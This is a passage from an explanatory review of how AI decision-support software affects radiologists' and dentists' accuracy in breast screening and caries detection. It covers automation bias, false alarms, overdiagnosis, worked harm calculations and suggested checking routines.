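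The 14 missed cancers may also have been unusual, because software does not miss cancers at random. The ones it misses may be faint enough for any small influence to change a radiologist's mind. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, avoided this problem by making up the AI results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with the made-up results. These results were wrong for 12 patients, with 8 false positives and 4 false negatives. The radiologists made more errors of both kinds when the results were wrong. Four false negatives are too few to measure the loss precisely, but the experiment makes it less likely that Taib and colleagues' result comes only from their choice of cancers. It also suggests that radiologists do not always resist false alarms as well as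 the NHS readers appeared to.

### Studies in which AI helped

Other studies have found that radiologists read better with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without software that scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100.

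Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. That area is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. In the readers' decisions about whom to recall, sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but chance could explain either change (p = 0.06 and p = 0.46). Reading time stayed at about 30 seconds.

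Radiologists looked at less of the breast when they used AI. The share close to a fixation fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while the time spent looking at the cancer itself rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search, which it is if the software has marked the right place. But a radiologist who looks at less of the breast is also less likely to find a cancer that the software missed. The study reports one average for all 75 cancers, so a gain on most of them could hide a loss on a few that the software missed.

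AI does not always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that radiologists covered more of the lungs when the software's marks were on the screen. They also looked at the lesions sooner and for longer, and spent more time on each image overall. The effect may depend on the type of image and on how the software displays its findings.

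One week after publishing the study by Taib and colleagues, *Radiology* published a much larger one by McCabe and colleagues. It covered more than 577,000 screening mammograms from 109 American sites, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), an announcement from the software's developer, DeepHealth. Sixty general radiologists and 35 breast specialists read the mammograms, according to *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). With AI, the general radiologists' cancer detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations, close to the specialists' rate of 4.76 with the same system. Their recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%, and a larger share of the women they recalled had cancer. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly.

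These results come from ordinary practice rather than a test set, which is a strength. However, McCabe works for DeepHealth, and the study added a specialist review as well as prompts. If the software flagged a mammogram as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast specialist reviewed the mammogram, a step DeepHealth calls the Safeguard Review. This review may account for some of the extra cancers detected. The radiologists also knew about it, which could have changed whom they recalled.

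The Safeguard Review can catch a cancer that the radiologist dismissed only if the software flagged it, because mammograms that the software rated as unsuspicious never reach the specialist. McCabe and colleagues also had no data on false negatives or on cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Their study shows that radiologists found more cancers with the whole system, but not how many they overlooked because the software had missed them.

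Pesapane compares the two July studies and concludes that the human reader explains the difference between them. Readers surely matter, but the studies also measured different things. Taib and colleagues reported sensitivity for the cancers that the software missed, while McCabe and colleagues counted every cancer that the system helped to find, so both results could hold for the same radiologists using the same software.

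### When the gains outweigh the losses

A simple formula shows how. Let s be the software's sensitivity, g the rise in the reader's sensitivity on cancers that the software marks, and h the fall on cancers that it misses. The software marks a share s of all cancers and misses the remaining share, 1 − s, so:

Net change in sensitivity = (s × g) − ((1 − s) × h)

The gain and the loss cancel out when the net change is zero, which gives:

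Break-even g = h × (1 − s) ÷ s

In the study by Taib and colleagues, h was 32 percentage points. To make up for a loss that large, readers need to gain only about 3.6 points on the marked cancers if the software finds 90% of cancers, but 13.7 points if it finds 70%. The table repeats the calculation for other values, including a loss half as large. These calculations are illustrative, and no study has measured all three quantities together in routine screening.

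| Software's sensitivity | Break-even gain if the loss is 32 points | Break-even gain if the loss is 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 70% | 13.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 65% | 17.2 points | 8.6 points |

The required gain may be impossible. If radiologists already find 90% of the marked cancers without help, they can gain at most 10 points. With software that finds 70% of cancers and a loss of 32 points, they would do worse overall even if they accepted every correct prompt. This might also explain why the specialists in McCabe and colleagues' study improved less than the general radiologists. Specialists probably find more of the marked cancers already, so prompts can help them less.

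The formula also shows that average sensitivity can rise even when readers miss many more of the cancers that the software misses. Sensitivity rose by about 5.6 points in the study by Gommers and colleagues. If their software found 90% of the cancers and readers lost 32 points on the others, a gain of just under 10 points on the marked cancers would produce the same average. Gommers told RSNA that over-reliance could lead to missed cancers but that the risk is relatively low, because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. Better software makes these losses rarer, but at 90% sensitivity, a 32-point loss on the missed cancers still lowers the reader's overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, more than half of the improvement in that study.

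These losses fall on the women whose cancers the software misses. If software with a sensitivity of 90% is used on 1,000 women with cancer, it marks 900 cancers and misses 100. If radiologists' detection rate rises by 10 percentage points for the marked cancers and falls by 32 points for the missed ones, they find 90 more of the marked cancers and 32 fewer of the missed ones. The hospital could correctly report that it detects 58 more cancers, although 32 women would have had a better chance if their radiologist had never seen the software's output.

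A clinic that wanted to use the formula would need its own figures, because sensitivity varies from clinic to clinic and the value of h comes from ten readers and 14 cancers. That value is also a difference between two medians, which need not equal the average reader's loss. The quantities in the formula also affect one another. As software improves, the cancers it still misses are likely to be harder to find, and the software cannot cause radiologists to miss cancers they would have missed anyway. But radiologists also trust better software more, which could make them less likely to find the cancers it misses.

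## False alarms, overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment

A breast cancer missed at screening usually goes undetected until the next screening round or until the woman notices a lump. After a false alarm, further tests give clinicians several chances to discover the mistake. The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how many of those chances come before irreversible treatment.

### From a false flag to an unnecessary biopsy

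Suppose again that software flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy women's mammograms. Among 1,000 women, 4 of whom have cancer, it flags about 100 healthy women and 3 or 4 women with cancer. The radiologist therefore has to reject nearly every flag. She calls back 10 healthy women if she accepts one false flag in ten, and 20 if the display leads her to accept one in five.

A woman who is called back has more X-ray views and often an ultrasound scan. Many false alarms end there. If doubt remains, the radiologist may ask her to return in six months or may take a biopsy, a small tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, describes the same steps, including biopsies that seldom find cancer, and argues that false positives cause more of the day-to-day burden of screening than overdiagnosis does.

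By the end of this sequence, a healthy woman may have had weeks of worry and a needle biopsy. She is unlikely to have cancer surgery, because the pathologist will normally find no cancer in the sample. The software's mark most influences the first decision, whether to call her back, and the later tests bring new evidence. But the mark can still affect those tests, for example if a radiologist orders a biopsy of a flagged area mainly for fear of a lawsuit.

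### Suggested grades and marks on the image

Researchers have studied the first decision most. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with a purported AI system suggesting a grade for each. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table combines the results with the radiologists' average experience, reported in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

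| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct grades after a right suggestion | Correct grades after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists graded an average of only 2 or 3 correctly, while very experienced radiologists graded 5 or 6 correctly. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would not have noticed that its junior staff were more likely to be misled by a wrong one.

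The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. These errors can lead directly to unnecessary tests, because a radiologist who moves a mammogram from "benign" to "suspicious" will normally recommend a biopsy.

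The size of the fall should be treated with some caution because it compares different mammograms, all of which came with a suggestion. It does not show how the radiologists would have graded the 12 on their own. Those 12 may have been harder to grade, which could explain some of the 60-percentage-point fall but probably not all of it. The study also counted any departure from the correct grade as an error, including small ones that would not have changed a woman's care.

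AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar experiment with real software, later led by Pesapane, the Milan radiologist. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's suggested grades by one category. When radiologists saw a shifted grade before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36%. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct grade to match it in 61 of 180, or 34%. Forming an opinion first therefore gave little protection, at least against a grade only one category off.

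Both rates fell to about half when the grade came with a heat map showing which parts of the image had influenced the software. But the radiologists used heat maps in the last of three rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with software that was often wrong. The experiment is a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in a clinic, because it had only six readers, half the cases were malignant, and the software's error rate was far above that of a normal product.

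The eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues seems at odds with these results, since its readers cleared more of the falsely flagged women with the software than without it. One likely reason is that the software displayed marks. A suggested grade gives the radiologist an answer she can adopt without examining anything in particular. A mark shows her where to look, and if she finds only normal tissue there, she has a reason to reject it. The heat-map result fits this explanation, because a heat map also shows her where to look.

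Experience may matter too, because Taib and colleagues' readers were about as experienced as the group that best resisted overly high grades in Dratsch and colleagues' study. The low suspicion scores on some marks may also have contributed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same readers both marks and grades, with and without scores.

Even so, readers in the eye-tracking study often failed to reject false flags. The median reader recalled more than half of the healthy women whom the software had flagged, and recalled even more of those same women when reading without it.

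### From a mark on a tooth to a filling

Dentists have no test like a breast biopsy to confirm suspected decay between two back teeth before treating it. A careful dentist can recheck the AI's mark or wait to see whether the dark area on the X-ray grows. If she drills straight away and the mark was wrong, she will find out only after removing sound enamel. The filling will eventually need replacing, often with a larger one.

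In *The ADEPT study*, Devlin, Williams and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 23 dentists to read 24 bitewing X-rays with or without AssistDent, software that marks suspected decay confined to the enamel. An expert panel had identified 65 such lesions and 241 healthy surfaces. Dentists using the software had a sensitivity of 75.8%, compared with 44.3% for those without it, but a specificity of 85.4%, compared with 96.3%.

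The average dentist with AI found 49 of the 65 lesions and wrongly marked 35 healthy surfaces, while the average dentist without it found 29 lesions and wrongly marked 9. The software therefore added about 20 correct findings and 26 false alarms per dentist. Devlin and colleagues summarise the change as a 71% increase in sensitivity and an 11% decrease in specificity. Both percentages are correct as relative changes, but the second makes it hard to see that the false-alarm rate almost quadrupled, from 3.7% to 14.6%.

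The balance would probably be worse in an ordinary practice. About one surface in five in the study had an enamel lesion, which the researchers acknowledge is more than in the general population. If only 5% of surfaces had one and the dentists' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a dentist using the software would find about 16 more lesions per 1,000 surfaces and mark about 104 more healthy surfaces as having lesions.

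Some of the increase in false alarms may be due to the way the software collected answers. AssistDent put arrows on the radiograph before the dentist started, and she could delete them or add her own. Any arrow she left in place counted as her finding, so a false flag stood unless she decided to delete it.

The gain in sensitivity is also questionable. The study counted a lesion as real if any one of at least three experts had marked it, so the reference standard probably included some doubtful lesions. The researchers had trained the software on other radiographs marked by the same panel, so it may have learned to flag doubtful shadows that at least one panel member would call decay. That would raise the AI group's measured sensitivity without necessarily helping patients.

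Devlin and colleagues accept that false alarms increased but argue that the risk to patients is minimal if dentists follow guidelines. Dentists should treat enamel lesions with advice on diet and cleaning, with fluoride, or sometimes by sealing the lesion with resin, none of which requires drilling. A patient with a false alarm might therefore receive only advice or fluoride that she did not need, while a patient whose real lesion was found early might avoid a filling.

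This is a reasonable defence if dentists follow the guidelines, but participants in the study were not asked how they would treat what they found. Three of the study's four authors also held posts at Manchester Imaging, the company that makes the software, two as directors and one as software manager.

### What dentists chose to do

Sarah Mertens led a randomised trial at Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, that did examine treatment. DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries* (2021) gives the results. Twenty-two dentists each read 20 bitewings, 10 with the program dentalXrai Pro. With the program, sensitivity rose from 72% to 81%, almost entirely because dentists found more enamel lesions, and specificity did not change significantly.

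Dentists chose invasive treatment, such as a filling, for 17% of enamel lesions without AI and 24% with it. For early dentine lesions, which have just passed beyond the enamel, the share rose from 55% to 66%.

The enamel result weakens the ADEPT defence. Even without AI, dentists would have drilled about one enamel lesion in six, so they were not reliably following the guidelines. The software also helped them find more of these lesions, so some of the increase in drilling may come from lesions they would otherwise have missed and left untreated.

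That explanation does not work for early dentine lesions, because AI did not help dentists find more of them. The software's mark may instead have made dentists more certain that a lesion was real, and so more willing to drill. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Amsterdam, gives this some support, because its readers became more confident with AI even when they graded a lesion incorrectly.

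Whether the additional fillings were unnecessary depends on how deep the lesions were. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues also asked a panel of three experienced dental radiologists to recommend treatment. The panel would have restored only 2 of 96 enamel lesions, but 35 of 52 (67%) outer dentine lesions. By that standard, the Berlin dentists chose to drill far too many enamel lesions, with or without AI, but their 66% rate for early dentine lesions was close to the panel's. The comparison is rough because the two groups assessed different patients and neither examined them in person, but it suggests that the enamel fillings are stronger evidence of overtreatment than the dentine fillings.

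The trial recorded decisions made on a screen, not actual treatment. A dentist treating a patient might be more cautious, or might be influenced by the patient's wishes and the fee for a filling. Commercial interest seems unlikely to explain the result. According to Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries*, Falk Schwendicke, who heads the Charité department behind the trial, co-founded the dentalXrai project, which later became a company. The researchers still warned that the software might increase overtreatment, which was against the company's interest.

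### Does earlier detection save teeth?

A filling today might be worthwhile if it prevents a larger one later. *Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection* (Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues, 2022) estimated the long-term effect by putting the trial's findings and treatment choices into a simulation. The simulation followed the back teeth of 31-year-olds for the rest of their lives, including repeat treatment, tooth loss and replacement.

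With or without AI, teeth lasted an average of 49 years and the average cost was €330. AI was the more cost-effective choice in 41% of the simulations, and reading without AI was in 43%. Schwendicke and colleagues conclude that the more invasive treatment cancelled out the benefit of better detection.

Other simulations are more favourable to AI. Sahoo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluation of AI-based oral disease screening*, reviewed four economic studies, including this one, and the other three found that AI saved money and preserved teeth for longer. In the most favourable study, teeth lasted 64 years at a cost of €298 with AI, and 62 years at a cost of €322 without it. But this advantage depended on dentists managing early lesions without fillings. The trial-based analysis used the treatments that dentists actually chose, so it probably better predicts what would happen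 if a practice bought the software and changed nothing else.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Schwendicke was the first author of three of the four studies, and all four were set in German dental care. Researchers with no stake in the software need to test the favourable models against records of the treatment patients received.

### Software that does not add false alarms

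AI does not always make dentists raise more false alarms. *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 dentists with no more than three years' experience. Each read 402 panoramic radiographs, which show both jaws in one image, with and without AI. The researchers randomised which condition came first. With AI, sensitivity rose by 15 percentage points and specificity hardly changed.

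The table compares these results with those of ADEPT and of the general dentists in the Amsterdam study. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Study and type of decay | Software alone | Dentists without AI | Dentists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues: enamel only | Not reported | 44.3%, 96.3% | 75.8%, 85.4% |
| Wu and colleagues: beyond the enamel | 79.2%, 98.4% | 67.4%, 97.2% | 82.4%, 97.4% |
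| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues: mostly early | 55%, 99% | 72%, 92% | 64%, 97% |

Wu and colleagues' software was more sensitive and more specific than the dentists who used it, so they could follow it more often without raising more false alarms. The task also differed from ADEPT's, because Wu and colleagues counted only decay that had passed beyond the enamel. This left out the faint early lesions that are hardest to distinguish from harmless shadows.

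In the Amsterdam study, the software was much less sensitive than the dentists but raised almost no false alarms. Across the study's 369 surfaces, the average general dentist raised about 11 fewer false alarms with AI and missed about 12 more lesions. The dental radiologists' results moved in the same direction. Each group had only six people and everyone read without AI first, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the three studies together suggest that dentists' errors become more like those of the software they use, whether it tends to raise false alarms or miss lesions.

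The Amsterdam software was a later version of dentalXrai Pro, the product in the Berlin trial. Sensitivity rose in Berlin and fell in Amsterdam. The change of version may not fully explain this, because the dentists and radiographs also differed. Still, a practice should not assume that a product will change the amount of treatment in the same direction as it did in an earlier trial.

Even in the favourable study, dentists raised many false alarms. Wu and colleagues report that 47.9% of the teeth that dentists marked as decayed when using AI actually had decay, although their sensitivity, specificity and tooth counts imply about 57%. On either figure, more than four in ten of the marked teeth were sound. About 40% of the patients without decay had at least one tooth marked, whether or not the dentists used AI. The researchers therefore recommend that dentists confirm a suspicious finding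 by examining the patient, and with a bitewing if necessary, before treating it. The study did not measure treatment. The researchers developed the software and declare no conflict of interest, although their affiliations include DeepCare, a company in Beijing.

### Correct flags on harmless disease

Checking a finding with a second examination protects a patient whose tooth is sound, but it does not help a patient with a real enamel lesion that would never have reached the dentine, because the examination will confirm the lesion. That patient avoids an unnecessary filling only if the dentist monitors the lesion instead, which is usually safe because decay tends to progress slowly and another radiograph can show whether the lesion has grown.

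With breast cancer, watching is a much harder choice. Suppose software marks a cluster of tiny calcium specks on a 70-year-old woman's mammogram. The radiologist agrees that they look suspicious, and a biopsy shows ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. A surgeon removes the affected tissue. If the cells would never have spread in her lifetime, she didn't need the operation, even though the diagnosis was correct. As with the 84-year-old woman with heart failure, confirming the diagnosis could not show whether the disease would ever have harmed her.

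Doctors always treat ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) once it is diagnosed, according to *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, a modelling study, so overdiagnosis of DCIS leads to overtreatment. Doctors have a reason to treat it, because surgery has a 20% to 50% chance of revealing invasive cancer, according to Wu, Bartak and Sharma (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*. Watching every DCIS instead of operating would spare some women surgery but leave others with an untreated invasive cancer.

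More accurate software would not solve overdiagnosis, because the usual accuracy figures count detecting a harmless DCIS as a success. To reduce it, software would have to predict which lesions will grow, and developers would need to train and test it on women's outcomes over many years.

### How common overdiagnosis is

The review of over-detection in breast screening gives estimates ranging from about 10% of cancers to more than 50%, depending on the method. A study led by Mark Ryser of Duke University estimated that about one in seven cancers detected by screening every two years was overdiagnosed, as Allegretto reports in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*.

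A new analysis by Sisse Helle Njor and colleagues suggests a lower figure. They re-examined all eight randomised trials of mammography and compared them with Danish regions that had introduced screening at different times. They concluded that the trials are consistent with overdiagnosis of less than 5%, according to HealthDay's *Less Overdiagnosis In Breast Cancer Screening Than Thought, Study Finds* (2026).

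The disagreement is largely about timing. When screening begins, the number of diagnoses rises because doctors find some cancers years early. Later it should fall, because those cancers have already been found. A researcher who stops counting too soon will mistake the early rise for overdiagnosis. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Reassess a Major Risk of Breast Cancer Screening* adds that women in the trials' control groups often had screening later, which also affects the comparison, and that Njor and colleagues accounted for this.

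### Whether AI adds to it

None of these estimates measures the effect of adding AI to screening. The most relevant evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without increasing false positives. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*. Finding such tumours early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

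HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the trial's later results. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates and the sensitivities of 80.5% and 73.8% imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next round, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light at a later screening, after a longer time, or never. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

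AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancer was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. These figures also leave open whether AI found more harmless disease, because a harmless cancer that nobody finds never becomes a known miss. Sensitivity can therefore stay almost the same while the number of overdiagnosed women rises. The number of in-situ cancers found per 1,000 women is more informative.

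Longer follow-up could show whether AI increases overdiagnosis. *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2025) defines overdiagnosis as the excess of DCIS in screened women over unscreened women. The equivalent for AI would be the number of extra cancers found over many years in women whose mammograms were read with AI, compared with women whose mammograms were read without it. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the second group will catch up as its cancers grow, but if AI also finds harmless cancers, a gap will remain.

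The comparison works only if the second group is still screened without AI. If a programme gives everyone AI after the first round, the software will start to find harmless cancers in the second group as well, and the gap will close even though both groups contain overdiagnosed women. Researchers would also need to report results by age and DCIS grade. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* notes that overdiagnosis is more likely in older women, but that short follow-up hides this.

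A larger trial could detect a smaller gap. The NHS has begun recruiting for EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted breast screening that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Whether it can measure overdiagnosis will depend on how long researchers count cancers and whether they keep a comparison group screened without AI.

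## Fitting the clinician's checks to the system's likely errors

Rechecking the software's flags cannot reveal a miss, however carefully the clinician does it, and searching the unflagged areas cannot expose a false alarm.

If software tends to miss disease, the clinician needs to search the whole image. If it tends to raise false alarms, she needs to confirm each flag independently before acting on it. The confirmation has to be independent because a shadow that caused a false alarm may also mislead a person who looks at it again, especially if the software has drawn a box around it. She can get evidence the software did not have by examining the tooth or taking a second X-ray from another angle.

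All detection software misses some findings and reports some false ones, so a clinician always needs to check for both. Knowing how often the system makes each error helps her decide where to spend extra time.

### Why checking only the flags is tempting

In the Cyprus bitewing study, an average film had two flagged surfaces and 13 unflagged ones, and about one flag in three was wrong. A dentist who checked only the flags would look at 14% of the surfaces and could catch 60% of the software's errors. The other 40% were all missed decay, and she would have to examine about 25 unflagged surfaces to find one lesion.

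Her experience with patients will probably strengthen the habit. When she examines a flagged tooth and finds it sound, she learns within minutes that the software was wrong. If she and the software both miss a lesion, she may not find out until the next X-ray a year or two later, and she may never find out if the patient changes dentist. So software that makes both errors equally often will seem to her to raise many false alarms and miss very little.

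The number of errors a clinician finds per surface is also a poor guide to where she should look, because some errors do far more harm than others.

### The harm left after checking

A simple expression takes this into account:

Residual harm = (misses × chance the clinician overlooks a miss × harm of an overlooked miss) + (false alarms × chance the clinician accepts a false alarm × harm of an accepted false alarm)

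The number of errors a diagnostic system makes depends on the software and the patients. The clinician reading the case can change only the chance that she misses an error. An extra check is therefore most useful where errors are common, where they do serious harm and where the check makes her much more likely to catch them.

Suppose a hospital runs software on 1,000 emergency head CTs, of which 100 show a bleed. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the software misses 10 bleeds and raises 45 false alarms. The radiologist also overlooks 20% of the bleeds it misses and accepts 20% of its false alarms. Suppose too that an accepted false alarm, which leads to a repeat scan and a night in hospital, causes 1 unit of harm, and an overlooked bleed causes 50.

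In the second example, a dentist's patients have decay on only 3% of surfaces. On 100 bitewings, software as accurate as in the Cyprus study would miss 12 lesions and raise 85 false flags. Suppose the dentist overlooks half of the missed lesions and drills 10% of the falsely flagged surfaces. An overlooked early lesion counts as 1 unit of harm, because it usually grows slowly and will probably show on the next X-ray. An unnecessary filling counts as 5, because it is irreversible. The table gives the results for both examples, and for the same dentist if 30% of surfaces have decay. All the chances and harms are invented, and a unit in the CT example does not equal a unit in the dental ones.

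| Example | Harm from misses | Harm from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 head CTs | 10 × 0.2 × 50 = 100 | 45 × 0.2 × 1 = 9 |
| 100 bitewings, 3% of surfaces decayed | 12 × 0.5 × 1 = 6 | 85 × 0.1 × 5 = 42.5 |
| 100 bitewings, 30% of surfaces decayed | 124 × 0.5 × 1 = 62 | 62 × 0.1 × 5 = 31 |

The radiologist should put her extra effort into searching unflagged scans. Halving the share of misses she overlooks would prevent 50 units of harm, while rejecting every false alarm would prevent only 9. For the dentist with healthier patients, halving the unnecessary fillings would prevent about 21 units, while finding every missed lesion would prevent only 6. Among patients with more decay, misses do more harm than false alarms, even though the software and the dentist's habits are the same. A dentist therefore cannot choose her checks from the product's accuracy figures alone.

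The answer also depends on how much harm each error does. If a false alarm on a head CT kept a stroke patient from receiving a clot-dissolving drug, it could do far more than 1 unit of harm. In the CT example, the two kinds of error would do equal harm if each accepted false alarm did about 11 units.

The chance that a clinician fails to catch an error by the system is the hardest figure to obtain, and the available figures are easy to misread. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which readers diagnosed lung tissue samples with and without software. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the final diagnosis matched its error in 93 (78%). But in 81 of those 93, the reader's diagnosis had also been wrong without the software, so only 12 readings changed from right to wrong.

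So the software errors that readers failed to catch were mostly in cases they also found hard, and removing the software would have prevented few of these errors. The expression counts all 93 because the patient is harmed whether or not the clinician would have made the same mistake alone. A better check could help in any of these cases.

Neither part of the expression covers overdiagnosis, because the flag in such a case is correct. The clinician has to consider overdiagnosis when she decides whether to treat.

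### A routine for misses

A dentist using software that tends to miss decay could work through a bitewing in this order:

1. Read the image without the software's output and write down the findings, which leaves a record of anything she later drops.
2. Search every region in a fixed order, for example along the upper teeth and back along the lower ones, looking at both sides of each tooth. The search then ends when she has covered the image, even if she expects to find nothing.
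3. Inspect the software's known weak spots, such as very small root lesions or teeth for which it produced no entry.
4. Look for disease outside the software's scope. Software for decay between the teeth may have no category for a cyst in the jaw, just as software for brain bleeds may not flag a skull fracture.
5. Compare earlier images and the patient's symptoms. A faint shadow that has grown since the last X-ray deserves attention, as does a painful tooth that the software left unflagged.

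Symptoms come late in this order because, like a prompt, they can narrow a search. Boyer, who teaches root canal treatment, says in *AI-Powered Clinical Decision Support Tools in Endodontic Education* that students are told to interpret the entire image but may miss a lesion at the tip of a root if the patient has not complained about it. Radiologists often have to know the symptoms before they start, and the fixed order then matters even more.

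The dentist turns on the prompts only after these steps. A prompt can give her a reason to add a finding, but she has little reason to delete one she has already examined just because the system did not flag it.

Even a complete search will miss some disease. Boyer cites a study in which clinicians diagnosing root lesions on X-rays of back teeth had a sensitivity of 65%. At most, the routine can bring a clinician up to her own best performance.

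### A routine for false alarms

The routine for false alarms is shorter, but some of its steps involve the patient:

1. Look for a harmless explanation. On a bitewing, two overlapping surfaces can look like decay. Near the tip of a root, the cause may be the sinus, a nerve opening or cemento-osseous dysplasia, a condition in which abnormal tissue replaces some of the bone.
2. Get evidence from another view or an examination. The dentist can take a second X-ray from a different angle, look at the tooth directly or test whether the pulp, the living tissue inside the tooth, is healthy. For a suspected breast cancer, the radiologist can use further X-ray views or an ultrasound scan.
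3. Decide separately whether the finding needs treatment. The dentist should be able to give a reason for a filling other than the fact that the decay is real.

Madern asks whether software can distinguish cemento-osseous dysplasia from infection in populations where the dysplasia is more common. Both can appear as a dark area at the tip of a root, but the dysplasia does not mean that the pulp is diseased. A dentist who acts on the image alone might perform a root canal on a healthy tooth. Boyer therefore advises dentists to test the pulp when they see such an area, and warns against assuming that every tooth with one needs a root canal.

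Looking at the flagged area again is often too weak a check, at least for beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan with and without software, at least four weeks apart, and half of the scans had at least one false flag. When the software raised false alarms, the share of readings that inexperienced radiologists rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced radiologists' ratings did not change.

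The inexperienced radiologists could study the same images as their seniors but still accepted many of the false flags. The eye-tracking study of mammograms suggested that a visible mark may be easier to reject than a suggested grade, but that probably depends on the reader knowing what normal anatomy looks like. A junior radiologist may need a colleague's opinion or another kind of scan to check a flag.

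The treatment decision also needs its own check, because a wrong output can affect it even when the clinician gets the diagnosis right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents graded breast images and chose what to do next while seeing AI estimates of cancer risk, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct grade despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They chose a wrong grade but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

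How much confirmation a flag needs depends on what the clinician plans to do about it. A dentist who only wants to recommend fluoride toothpaste can reasonably act on a doubtful flag. Before drilling, she should have evidence from outside the flagged image or, if the lesion is shallow, wait and take another X-ray.

### Experiments with unaided reading first

Reading the images unaided first is the most common advice, and some evidence supports it. In older experiments on computer-aided detection, participants who searched before seeing the cues missed fewer cancers overall. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, radiologists read each mammogram without the software's marks and then with any marks it had made, which shows that this arrangement can work on a large scale. But the trial tested a whole screening procedure, so its results don't isolate the effect of reading order.

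*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the order more directly, with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so committing to an answer first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. They also found the output less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

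Clinicians can still abandon a correct answer after an unaided first reading. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who made an estimate alone and then revised it with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one after incorrect advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which protected them from bad advice but may have led them to ignore good advice.

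The rate was 34% in the Milan mammography experiment, but the two tasks differed too much to compare directly. Radiologists may also find it unusually easy to accept a grade only one category away from their own.

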